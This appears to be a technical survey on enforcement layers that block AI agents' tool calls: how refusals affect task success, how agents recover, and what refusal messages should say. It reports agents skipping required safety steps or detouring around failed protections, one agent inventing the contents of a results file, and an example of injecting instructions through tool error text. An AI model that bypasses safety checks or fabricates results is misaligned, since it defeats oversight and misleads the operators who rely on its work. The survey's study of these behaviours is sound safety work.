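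Customer-service tasks are closer to ordinary use, because most of the customers aren't attackers. On τ²-bench, *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared no enforcement with two kinds of refusal. Agents succeeded in 72.7% of tasks without enforcement, 70.9% when each refusal came with feedback, and 68.9% when it didn't. Only the 3.8-point loss without feedback was statistically significant. Across the two guarded settings, the enforcement layer blocked 1,702 calls before they ran. Neither setting ended the run, but the small losses show that refusals left most of the agents' success intact. Ending the run at the first refusal would have put at risk every success that included a refused call.

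*Think Before You Act* covers the opposite situation, where the agent itself tries to end the run. In simulated telephone support, the enforcement layer sent an agent back if it tried to hand a customer over to a person before completing the required troubleshooting. It also checked changes to the customer's account. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two checks, but the gains are consistent with many runs still being able to succeed when the agent tried to stop.

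### Alternatives to ending the run at the limit

Soft-block needs a retry limit because an agent may never find a permitted route, but reaching the limit doesn't have to end the run. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), when an agent uses up its retries, the enforcement layer permanently blocks only the disputed call. Like Claude Code's auto mode, it also escalates to a person, who receives the full history of the run and all the feedback so far. This keeps the completed work available.

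*Think Before You Act* breaks the deadlock by letting the agent proceed. Its check on changes to data allows two revisions, and the agent's next proposal then goes through unchecked. A faulty check therefore can't keep the agent stuck, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden change can carry it out. That might be reasonable for a check that often rejects harmless edits, but it would be a poor choice for payments.

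Bringing in a person is most useful when false alarms repeat, because neither retrying nor starting a new run will get past a check that wrongly blocks a necessary call. If no one is available to step in, the operator has to decide whether an unfinished job or a forbidden action would do more damage. For a forbidden payment, it is safer to keep the call blocked, and the enforcement layer can still let the agent finish work that doesn't depend on the payment.

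## Does enforcement help or hurt capable models?

An agent that continues after a blocked action can still do worse than one with no enforcement. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, five of the seven models, including the three most accurate, gave fewer correct answers under block-and-warn than under no enforcement.

| Model | Accuracy, unenforced | Accuracy, block-and-warn | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
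| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 84.2% | −14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 71.1% | −23.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 76.7% | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 78.6% | +23.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 91.1% | +40.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 40.3% | −3.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 30.0% | −2.5 |

Two models account for all of the 1.9-point average gain that the paper reports. Without Gemma-4-31B, the average would be a loss of 4.4 points. Elkoussy and Perez also write that block-and-warn helps most models on both compliance and accuracy, but their figures support this only for compliance.

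With 360 runs per setting, a difference of three points is well within the margin of error, so the two least accurate models may have lost no accuracy. Kimi-K2.6's loss is borderline. Qwen3.5-397B gave 53 fewer correct answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 84 fewer, losses far too large to be due to chance.

Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 while their accuracy fell. An operator who tracked only compliance would have concluded that the warnings were working.

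### Why the accurate models lost answers

The scores for individual types of rule give some idea of what happened. The table shows the share of checks each model passed, first without enforcement and then under block-and-warn.

| Model | Full order of calls | Prescribed branch | Exact arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% → 77.8% | 99.8% → 86.9% | 99.6% → 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% → 66.4% | 94.6% → 82.4% | 96.1% → 76.2% |
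| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% → 77.2% | 98.6% → 89.9% | 95.7% → 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% → 76.1% | 65.2% → 89.2% | 68.1% → 80.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% → 91.1% | 100% → 100% | 94.8% → 87.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% → 71.1% | 86.2% → 79.4% | 94.4% → 79.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% → 50.6% | 86.9% → 64.9% | 83.0% → 65.0% |

All seven models followed the prescribed order more often under enforcement. The five models whose accuracy fell got worse at choosing the right branch and using the right arguments. The two whose accuracy rose did not get worse at choosing branches, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved on every type of rule.

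One explanation is that each task's rules came from a single reference trace, so they forbade other routes to the right answer. Suppose an agent has a list containing 3 and 8, and must send odd numbers to `tool_c` and even ones to `tool_b`, then add up the results. The reference trace handles 3 first, so the rules require `tool_c` before `tool_b`. An agent that handles 8 first breaks the order rule but gets the same total, 21, because `tool_c` still turns 3 into 10 and `tool_b` still turns 8 into 11.

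If each run has one check on the full order, at least 79% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unenforced runs and at least 37% of Qwen3.5-397B's broke that order and still ended with the right number. These runs may still have disobeyed the procedure in the prompt, but correcting them could not produce more right answers.

The rules that require exactly as many calls to each tool as the reference trace contains could do more direct damage. Suppose the reference has two calls to `tool_b`, and the agent makes two but gets the argument wrong in one. The live check never fired on exact arguments in these experiments, so the wrong call runs. The corrected call is then the third, and the count rule forbids it. The agent could still make the call by repeating it, but agents almost never did that after a warning about counts.

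Warnings also use up calls. The budget was 10d + 10 calls at difficulty d, and the longest reference traces at the fourth level need about 45 of the 50 calls allowed. Gemma-4-26B made about ten more calls per run under block-and-warn, so it could have run out on long tasks if refused calls count towards the budget. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also made extra calls and still gained, although its gain shrank from 22 points on the easiest tasks to 14 on the hardest. Extra calls are therefore not always harmful, but they may explain some losses on long tasks. Repeating the experiment with a larger budget would show how many of those losses they caused.

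The branch scores are evidence against another possible explanation, that warnings confused the models into choosing the wrong route. Under block-and-warn, the layer blocks calls to the forbidden branch's tool, and agents overrode a block only twice in all the experiments. A failed branch check should therefore nearly always mean that the agent never called the prescribed tool. Qwen3.5-397B failed 0.2% of these checks without enforcement and 13.1% with it.

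So the accurate models mostly seem to have skipped steps. Scores on the exact-argument check also fell, and a missing call fails that check too. It isn't clear from the scores why the agents skipped steps, but an agent may have taken a refusal as final, lost its place in the procedure, or used up its budget.

Gemma-4-26B followed the full order much more often after warnings, so it doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation for the weaker models, which is that they could not use warnings. Some of its mistakes were not covered by any rule. On one template, it satisfied 96.5% of the weighted rules without enforcement but got only 6.7% of the answers right. That template requires the agent to add up the results itself, and no rule covers addition. Similarly, Qwen3-Next-80B passed 94.4% of the checks on exact arguments but got fewer than half of its answers right, so there were few relevant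 mistakes for the enforcement layer to detect.

Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they have no principled account of when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

### Rescued and disrupted runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, offer a simple way to count the two effects. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, and it can disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let s be the success rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of succeeding runs that it disrupts. Then

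change in success rate = (1 − s)·r − s·d

Suppose r is 0.3 and d is 0.1. If the agent succeeds half the time, the intervention rescues 15 runs in every hundred and disrupts 5, a gain of 10 points. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, it rescues 1.5 and disrupts 9.5, a loss of 8 points. The intervention is the same in both cases, but the better agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to lose. It helps only when

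s < r / (r + d)

which here means a success rate below 75%.

Elkoussy and Perez published only totals, but for a very accurate model these almost determine d, the share of otherwise successful runs that enforcement disrupts. Qwen3.5-397B failed 4 of its 360 runs without enforcement, so block-and-warn disrupted between 14.9% of the successful runs (if it rescued none of the four) and 16.0% (if it rescued all four). For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same reasoning gives a disruption rate between 25% and 31%. Gemma-4-31B improved under block-and-warn, which is possible only if block-and-warn rescued at least 82% of its failing runs.

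A model's success rate alone does not predict the result. If the rescue rate r and the disruption rate d were the same for every model, the least accurate models would have gained the most, but they did not. If Gemma-4-26B's disruption rate were 15%, like Qwen3.5-397B's, its result would mean that the warnings rescued under 4% of its failing runs.

These rates also include chance variation. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task on each run and the intervention has no effect, comparing runs with and without it will seem to show that it rescued 60% of the failures and disrupted 40% of the successes. The rescues and disruptions cancel out in the total, but anyone who looks only at the disrupted runs will blame the intervention for ordinary variation.

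### An accurate predictor that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues tested interventions based on predicted failure. They trained a small language model, the critic, to read an agent's steps and predict whether the run would fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic scored 0.94 on AUROC. This measures how well a predictor ranks failures above successes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

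When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either rolled back the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place and warned the agent that it would probably fail. Each agent had 15 actions, and the software could intervene up to three times. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with corrected ones, making four versions. The table shows the success rate without intervention and the range of success rates across the four versions.

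| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several sources) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
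| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version outperformed the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only clear gain was on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, which nearly always fails there without help.

Capability explains only part of this. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 had similar success rates on HotPotQA, but the interventions lowered GLM-4.7's rate by at most 4 points and MiniMax-M2.1's by more than 25. Vasudev and colleagues report a disruption-to-recovery ratio of 7.3 to 1 for MiniMax-M2.1. If that is the ratio of d to r, interventions would help it only on tasks where it fails more than 88% of the time. The interventions also hurt a weak agent, Qwen-3-8B, even though it failed 81% of its GAIA tasks.

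A better critic would probably not have changed much. Vasudev and colleagues found that critics with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than critics with 0.6 billion, probably because there was too little varied training data. They also estimate that even perfect prediction would add at most 4 to 8 points, because agents often cope badly when corrected mid-run.

The paper reports that its formula correctly predicted the direction of every effect. This is a real test only if the rescue rate (r) and disruption rate (d) come from different runs than the result. Otherwise, the formula is just arithmetic and cannot be wrong. A pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks provided such a test. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of these tasks, with a rescue rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, so the formula predicted a gain of 4.7 points. The gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 1.1 to 2.8 points, so the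 formula got the direction right but overestimated the size.

The critic warned agents that they were likely to fail, without identifying a particular mistake. A refusal from an enforcement layer can include the rule and the permitted alternative, so rule-based checks may rescue more runs and disrupt fewer than the critic did.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Xiao and colleagues in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. Success rose when a component called a router decided when to intervene.

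A study by Wang, Wen and colleagues suggests why a correct warning can fail to rescue a run. They had Anthropic's Claude annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of them, but the response did not completely remove the error in any of the 95. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief. The sample excluded any run that a warning had saved, so these figures don't measure how often warnings rescue runs.

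### When a violation predicts failure

In contrast to these losses, gpt-5.2 gained about 10 points on the airline tasks, probably because the checks caught actions that would have made the task fail, such as forbidden cancellations. Without the checks, gpt-5.2 usually failed the tasks in which they fired.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on AgentLTL's tasks were nearly the opposite. If we again assume one order check per run, at least 93% of the runs in which it broke the prescribed order still ended with the right answer. A refusal could therefore have corrected the answer in at most 7% of those runs.

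The formula therefore uses the success rate among runs where the layer would intervene. A model can be very capable overall and still fail most of the runs in which it breaks a particular rule, in which case enforcing that rule can help it. If the model usually succeeds despite breaking the rule, enforcement will probably lower its success rate, so the operator needs another reason to enforce the rule.

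### How strong models respond to instructions and refusals

Zhang and colleagues compare weaker and stronger agents more directly. They simulated purchasing projects and varied how the agent learned which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. In the first setting, the agent had only the conversation. In the second, it also saw an accurate checklist. In the third, it received an instruction at each turn, such as "already done". In the fourth, the layer also refused any step that conflicted with the record. The table shows the share of 128 fifteen-step projects that the agent completed without a mistake.

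| Agent | Conversation only | Checklist | Instruction | Instruction and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32% | 36% | 75% | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | 63% | 88% | 95% | 93% |

Adding refusals to the instructions raised the weakest agent's score by 22 points and that of the next weakest, Qwen3-235B, by 11, but made no clear difference for the strongest. Qwen3-235B's gain depends on the scoring, because Zhang and colleagues counted a step as carried out if the agent quoted its completion code while declining to do it. When they stopped counting such cases, the gain was no longer clear.

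DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results suggest that clear instructions can leave enforcement little to do. With reasoning on and only the conversation to go by, the model correctly completed 16 of 32 projects when the brief didn't say that each step should happen only once. Adding a sentence that said so raised this to all 32, though the sample is small.

Stronger agents also obeyed more reliably. When told to leave a step alone, Qwen3.6-35B complied 85% of the time, Qwen3-235B 95% (97% with reasoning), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 100%. An obedient agent benefits from correct instructions but also follows wrong ones.

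Zhang and colleagues tested this by having another model reword the user's requests. The layer had to match each request to a step in the project, and its accuracy fell from 100% to just under 98%. Over the 44 turns of a project, that is about one wrong match. The success rate fell from 92% to 58% with instructions alone and from 100% to 78% with refusals as well, because the agent might be told that an unfinished step was already done and then skip it. Agents with only the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before.

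The accurate models in AgentLTL's experiments may also have obeyed mistaken refusals, which could explain why they left out required steps. Nobody has tested this on those tasks, for example by telling the agents that a warning might be wrong.

The layer's mistakes also limited the best results in the purchasing projects. Across ten sets of runs with Qwen3-235B and refusals, the agent left out 68 steps it should have carried out. The layer had wrongly recorded 35 of these steps as blocked.

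Enforcement can hurt agents of any ability when the enforcement layer has to make a difficult judgment. Zhang and colleagues also used PM-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when an earlier intention has become due. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded 63% of the time with only the conversation and 72% with a record of its intentions. Its success rate fell to 55% when the layer refused every action it judged not to be due. The layer refused about 22 actions per run, but 17 of them were due. Qwen3-235B also did best when it only saw the record, with 77% success, compared with 70% to 72% under the two stronger settings. These results come from one week of benchmark data, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

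Model size is a poor guide to which agents benefit from enforcement. Qwen3.6-35B was the weaker agent in the purchasing projects but the stronger one on the airline tasks, where it rarely attempted a forbidden change and the enforcement layer made no clear difference. An operator would learn more from how often the agent breaks the rules in its actual work and what happens in the runs where it does.

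### What this means for stronger models

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI has released more capable models since gpt-5.2, and the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Kimi models in the other tests also trail the current leaders. This matters less on AgentLTL's tasks, because Qwen3.5-397B solved 98.9% of them and a perfect model would score only about one point higher. At 98.9% accuracy, enforcement that fixed every failing run would still lower accuracy if it made more than about 1% of the successful runs fail.

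The best models still fail some harder tasks, so enforcement could help there. How much it could help depends on how many of those failures involve a broken rule, and none of these studies measured that for the newest models.

Operators can measure whether enforcement helps or hurts their own agent. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time without the intervention, only two or three tasks would fail, far too few to estimate the rescue rate (the share of failures that enforcement turns into successes). But rescuing all of them would add only about 5 percentage points to its success rate, so the disruption rate (the share of successes that enforcement turns into failures) matters more, and the pilot has 47 or 48 successes from which to estimate it. If enforcement disrupts a tenth of those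 successes, about five tasks will go wrong.

The operator should also run the same tasks a second time without enforcement. Some tasks will succeed in one run and fail in the other by chance, so only disruptions beyond that number should be attributed to the enforcement layer.

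## What agents do after a refusal

How much a refusal disrupts a run depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the enforcement layer blocks the agent from uploading `report.pdf` because the agent has not scanned it. The agent might recover by scanning the file and then uploading it. It might also give up, keep retrying the same upload, or bypass the check, for example by pasting the report into an e-mail that no rule covers.

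In Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, agents rarely repeated a refused call exactly. Other studies followed refused agents for longer.

### How often refused agents recover

*LEANGUARD* tracked every refused action by five Qwen models on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. In one setting, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. An action counted as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and the call then ran.

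| | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct refused actions | 620 | 526 |
| Attempts per action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Recovered actions | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Adding hints to refusals made agents less repetitive and more likely to recover. Task completion also rose by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points for four of the five models. It fell for the largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, but probably not because of the hints. Of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare refusals, 35 involved no refusal when hints were available, so the model saw no hints in them.

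Recovery rates were below 10% partly because many of the refused calls had no acceptable version. Nearly a third of the blocked calls did not fit the agent's own tools, mostly because telecom agents tried to operate the customer's phone themselves. Other calls, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, were against policy whatever the agent did first. An agent that drops such a call has reacted correctly, but the call still counts as unrecovered.

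In 252 of the refusals, the problem was the value of an argument. For 88 of these, a search program run afterwards found a small edit that the rules would accept, most often a refund to the original payment method. The agents made the same edit themselves in 22 of the 88 cases and completed the task in 16 of those, compared with only 7 of the other 66. The agents never saw the program's suggestions, and those that found the edit may have been doing better anyway, so it is unclear how many of the other runs would have succeeded with a suggestion.

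*MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, also compared a refusal that gives no reason with one that leaves the agent entirely uninformed. It reran 70 tasks under attack with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and measured what happened after the first refusal.

| Message after a refusal | User's task still completed | Repeated refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the failed condition | 50.0% | 56% |
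| "Tool call denied" | 32.5% | 70% |
| None | 34.9% | 77% |

The percentages are consistent with 40 runs with the generic message and 43 with no message, so these gaps could be due to chance. But they are in the same direction as the results from *LEANGUARD*. Even with an explanation, more than half of the refused agents were refused again.

### How a refusal differs from a tool failure

Many experiments on recovery involve tools that fail rather than enforcement layers that refuse. Their findings about how agents react probably carry over to refusals, because in both cases the agent receives a message instead of the result it asked for. But the right reaction is often different. Repeating the same call may well work after a dropped connection, whereas after a plain block it will fail until something else changes, for instance until the agent has scanned the file.

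*NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes a customer who confirmed a flight booking that then failed because of a data-format error. The agent silently tried again, and the system blocked the attempt because the policy requires confirmation immediately before each change and the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent reported the block and transferred the customer to a person, with a summary that named the rule. It could probably have finished the booking by asking the customer to confirm again.

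### The same error in different places

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether an agent's next action depends on where an error message appears. Six open-weight models handled simulated requests, such as looking up a flight, and the tool they called returned one of three kinds of error. The right action was to repeat the call after a temporary error, to call again with a corrected value after a fixable one, and to stop and tell the user after a permanent one, such as a missing permission.

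Agent software normally leaves the error in the tool's result. The researchers also tried deleting the failed call and its result from the conversation and describing the call and the error in a note added to the user's message. They tested both arrangements with and without one sentence of guidance. For permanent errors, the guidance was that neither retrying nor changing the arguments would help, and that the model should tell the user what had happened.

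The table gives the share of correct next actions, averaged over the six models, with 60 conversations per model for each figure.

| Place of the error | Guidance | Temporary: repeats the call | Fixable: corrects the call | Permanent: stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's result | None | 35% | 47% | 84% |
| Tool's result | One sentence | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| Note, failed call deleted | None | 99% | 96% | 64% |
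| Note, failed call deleted | One sentence | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Both changes helped with temporary and fixable errors. Without guidance, however, the note also led some models to call the tool again when they should have stopped. After a permanent error, Qwen2.5-7B always stopped when the message was in the tool's result, but only 30% of the time when the message was in a note. Adding the sentence of guidance brought this back to 100%.

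The results for fixable and permanent errors are the most relevant to refusals, because a refusal over a wrong argument resembles a fixable error and an outright prohibition resembles a permanent one. The experiment has no equivalent of a refusal over a missing step, where the agent must make a different call before repeating the first. The gains on temporary errors have little bearing on refusals, because promptly repeating a blocked call is the wrong response.

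Llama-3.1-8B almost never stopped after a permanent error. It stopped in 1 of 60 conversations when the error stayed in the tool's result, in 6 of 60 when guidance accompanied the error there, and in none with the note. With the note and guidance, it usually kept calling the tool until it reached the turn limit. Stronger wording made no difference, and the model stopped in none of 60 conversations even when instructed not to call any tool again. But when the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

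A second study, covering 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, tested this arrangement on new scenarios. Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note followed in a new message. It never stopped when the failed call was missing, wherever the note appeared. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases in the usual arrangement, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and the note added. For the other 11 models, keeping the call made almost no difference on average. Keeping the call is therefore the safer default for a layer that may have to work with any model.

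The synthetic conversations were short. When Woo and colleagues inserted errors into recorded sessions of a coding agent, the two models they tested chose a correct action in only 56% and 58% of cases, even with the failed call kept and the note added. That was still 34 percentage points better than with the usual setup.

In another of their tests, which comes closer to a refusal, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that rejected every request because the agent lacked an access token. The agent ran on two Qwen models, with six tasks for each. When the software added the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs after a single request. Without the note, it averaged 7.7 requests per run with the smaller model and 3.8 with the larger. In 5 of those 12 runs, it wrote a results file whose contents it must have invented, since it had no data. Two of the runs that mentioned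 the access error also left an invented file. Twelve pairs of runs are too few for reliable rates, but the invented files show a kind of workaround that a rule about access would not catch, because writing a file is normally allowed.

### Detours around a failed safety step

In those tests, the agents had no other route to the data. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which another route was open but unsafe. Each task required a safety step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, backing up a file before changing it, or validating access before querying a database. The researchers ran seven models with everything working, with random faults, and with faults targeted at the service that carried out the safety step. No enforcement layer stopped the agents from continuing without that step.

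After a fault, agents went ahead unprotected in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults (16.5%) and 9 of 247 runs with random faults (3.6%). Part of the difference is because agents did not encounter faults equally often in the two settings. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so an operator who checked only the finished work would not have noticed the problem.

Faults explain only part of the unsafe behaviour. Agents also lost protection in 84 of 251 runs without faults (33.5%). GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it had acted without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its own.

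Clearer information about the failure did not reliably help. A further experiment with four models varied how the safety service reported its failure. Agents lost protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete check, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. In 68 runs, agents continued unprotected operations after a verification tool had correctly reported that protection was missing.

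The figures show what some agents try when the permitted way to do a task becomes unavailable. They do not measure how often a refusal causes an unsafe workaround, because none of these agents had been refused.

### Blocking with and without recovery guidance

Ma and colleagues then built an enforcement system, ARGUS, and tested it on the same kinds of task. With four models, they compared no enforcement, a block with a generic message, and a block with guidance on what was missing and how to recover. Agents had the same tools in all three settings, so the guidance did not give them any extra options. In half the runs, the first three calls to the safety service failed.

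Without enforcement, agents often finished these disrupted tasks unsafely. Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36, but only 7 with the required protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36, 19 of them with the protection.

Blocking prevented the unsafe operations, but some agents then got stuck. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 disrupted tasks with a generic block and 21 of 33 when the block included guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task with the block alone, which left little room for improvement, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly with guidance. When the researchers matched runs by task, the gain was 22.2 points for DeepSeek Flash (interval 8.3 to 36.1) and 30.6 points for GPT-4o mini. Only the DeepSeek Flash gain is clear, because the interval for GPT-4o mini reaches zero.

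All 97 losses of protection in this experiment occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with it. A working block should prevent these losses whatever message the agent receives, but the message affects how many tasks the agent can still finish. Similarly, agents in Mou and colleagues' tests finished more tasks with feedback than after an abort.

### How a requirement survives a change of plan

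ARGUS attaches each requirement to an effect, such as a file leaving the company, rather than to a tool or a step in the agent's plan. The agent can change its tools or its whole procedure, and the requirement still applies. When the agent proposes an action aₜ in state sₜ, the layer takes the relevant requirements O(P, aₜ, sₜ) from a policy P that the agent cannot edit. It then finds those that the evidence so far, Eₜ, does not satisfy:

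Uₜ = { o ∈ O(P, aₜ, sₜ) : o is not satisfied by Eₜ in state sₜ }

The action can run only if Uₜ is empty.

If the scanner fails, the scan remains an unmet requirement. The agent's earlier permission to upload is still valid, so the agent only needs another way to scan the file. The evidence applies to a particular version of the file and a particular destination, so if the agent edits the file after scanning it, the old scan no longer counts.

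The agent doesn't have to follow the original procedure. If the backup service is down, it can make an ordinary copy of the file instead, as long as it does so before the edit and the copy matches the original file exactly. A copy made after the edit does not count, even though the two operations are the same.

An agent can also submit a whole recovery plan in advance. ARGUS tests the plan on copies of the files and, if every step passes, issues a single-use approval. It checks each step again during execution because the files may have changed. Agents rarely used this feature. ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment, and agents executed 21 of them, so plan checking cannot explain most of the extra completed tasks.

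The guarantee depends on every sensitive operation passing through the layer, the layer testing each requirement correctly, and nothing relevant changing between the final check and the action. The layer also needs current information about permissions. In scripted tests, the basic version of ARGUS relied on permissions recorded at the start of the session and rejected none of 112 operations whose authority had since expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. A version that looked up permissions again before each operation rejected all 112.

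### Feedback that names the missing evidence

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, used specific feedback to address a different problem. Coding agents often edit a program before they have read enough of it. Such an edit breaks no safety rule, but it may be wrong because the agent overlooked other code that depends on the function it changed.

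Their system, ECLoop, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description of the bug and proposes conditions for an edit or a final submission. For example, the agent may have to inspect every function that calls the one it wants to change.
2. Ordinary software links each condition to actual functions and files, and discards conditions that it cannot check.
3. As the agent works, the software marks conditions as met based on the files the agent has opened and the commands it has run. The agent's own claim to have investigated something does not count.
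4. If the agent proposes an edit too early, ECLoop holds it and returns a list of the unmet conditions that apply to that edit. After three holds on the same target, it lets the edit through and records what was missing.

The researchers tested ECLoop on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In a simple agent program, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 56.2% to 68.0% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6%. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 40.4% to 50.8% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 74.8% to 79.8%. Agents also used slightly fewer tokens, probably because they spent less time on unsuccessful fixes.

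These results look much better than those of the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested, which warned agents only that they were likely to fail. In the simple program, MiniMax-M2.5 with ECLoop solved 33 tasks that it had failed without it (a rescue rate of 27%) and failed 9 that it had solved (a disruption rate of 2.4%). If those rates held for other agents, ECLoop would help any agent that succeeds on less than about 92% of tasks. Both rates include some chance variation, and the two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

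Xu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5-mini on a sample of 100 tasks. The agent solved 68 with the full system and 63 without the running guidance on what was still missing. It solved 58 when the guidance remained but nothing held the edits back, and also 58 when a prose summary replaced the individual conditions. These differences could partly be noise, but they suggest that agents benefit from a precise list of conditions and that the list works better when the layer enforces it. The study did not compare ECLoop's feedback with a bare refusal, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from naming the evidence.

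### What to put in a refusal message

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example of a structured refusal. When an agent tries to e-mail private data after reading untrusted content, the message names the blocked call, gives the reason, and suggests not sending e-mail to external addresses. That should discourage a retry, but the agent still has to work out how to finish the task. The most useful content depends on why the layer refused:

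| Reason for the refusal | Useful next action | What the message needs |
|---|---|---|
| An argument is wrong | Correct it and call again | The argument at fault and a value that the rule accepts |
| An earlier step is missing | Carry out the step, then repeat the call | The step, the exact file or record it applies to, and any evidence that is still valid |
| The agent lacks permission | Ask someone who can grant it | The exact permission and who can give it |
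| The rule forbids the action outright | Drop it and do the rest of the task | A statement that no change will make the call acceptable, and the work that can continue |

In every case the message should also state that the call did not run, because an agent that misses this may report the action as done. For the unscanned report, a good message might read:

> The upload of `report.pdf` did not run. Files need a malware scan before upload, and the current version has not been scanned. Scan it, then repeat the upload. You still have permission to use the `client` folder. If no scanner is available, leave the file where it is and tell the user.

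A person has to resolve a refusal caused by a missing permission. *AC4A* (2026), another access-control system, has a mode in which the agent asks the user for the missing permission and, where possible, reports exactly which access the system denied. The user can then grant only that permission.

Advice in a refusal message has to agree with the check itself, or an agent could follow the advice and still be refused again. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a model both advises the agent and decides when to unblock a tool. The model is instructed never to recommend a call while leaving that call blocked.

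Some rules are impossible to satisfy, so no advice after a refusal can help the agent comply. *NOMOS* found a draft rule that blocked tools until the customer had proved who they were. The blocked tools included the two look-ups the agent needed to identify the customer. The same fault appeared in 4 of 53 draft rules for a shop, and the remedy was to exempt the look-ups from the rule.

Telling agents that they may stop can also make them stop too often. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses in which a failed prerequisite sometimes means the agent should stop. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 79% of such cases, up from 23%. But its rate of correctly continuing sound analyses fell from 82% to 67%. Even with this permission, 12 of the 13 agents tested stopped correctly less than half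 the time. A refusal message can partly avoid this trade-off if it limits the stop to one action and lists the work that remains.

Security is one reason to keep messages short. *KAIJU* (2026) argues for generic errors because detailed reasons can help an agent learn a policy's limits. An operator can often withhold how a check works and still name the permitted next step. The layer should also write the message from its own rules and records, not copy text from tools. Woo and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled a tool's error text could use it to give the agent instructions, because their note repeats that text inside a user message, which models tend to treat as more authoritative than tool output.

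## When the agent has already changed something

Blocking a call prevents only that call. If the agent has only read files and looked up records, the enforcement layer can block the call or end the run without changing anything outside the agent. If an earlier call has taken a payment or deleted a file, that change remains whatever the layer does next, and stopping the run can cause further harm.

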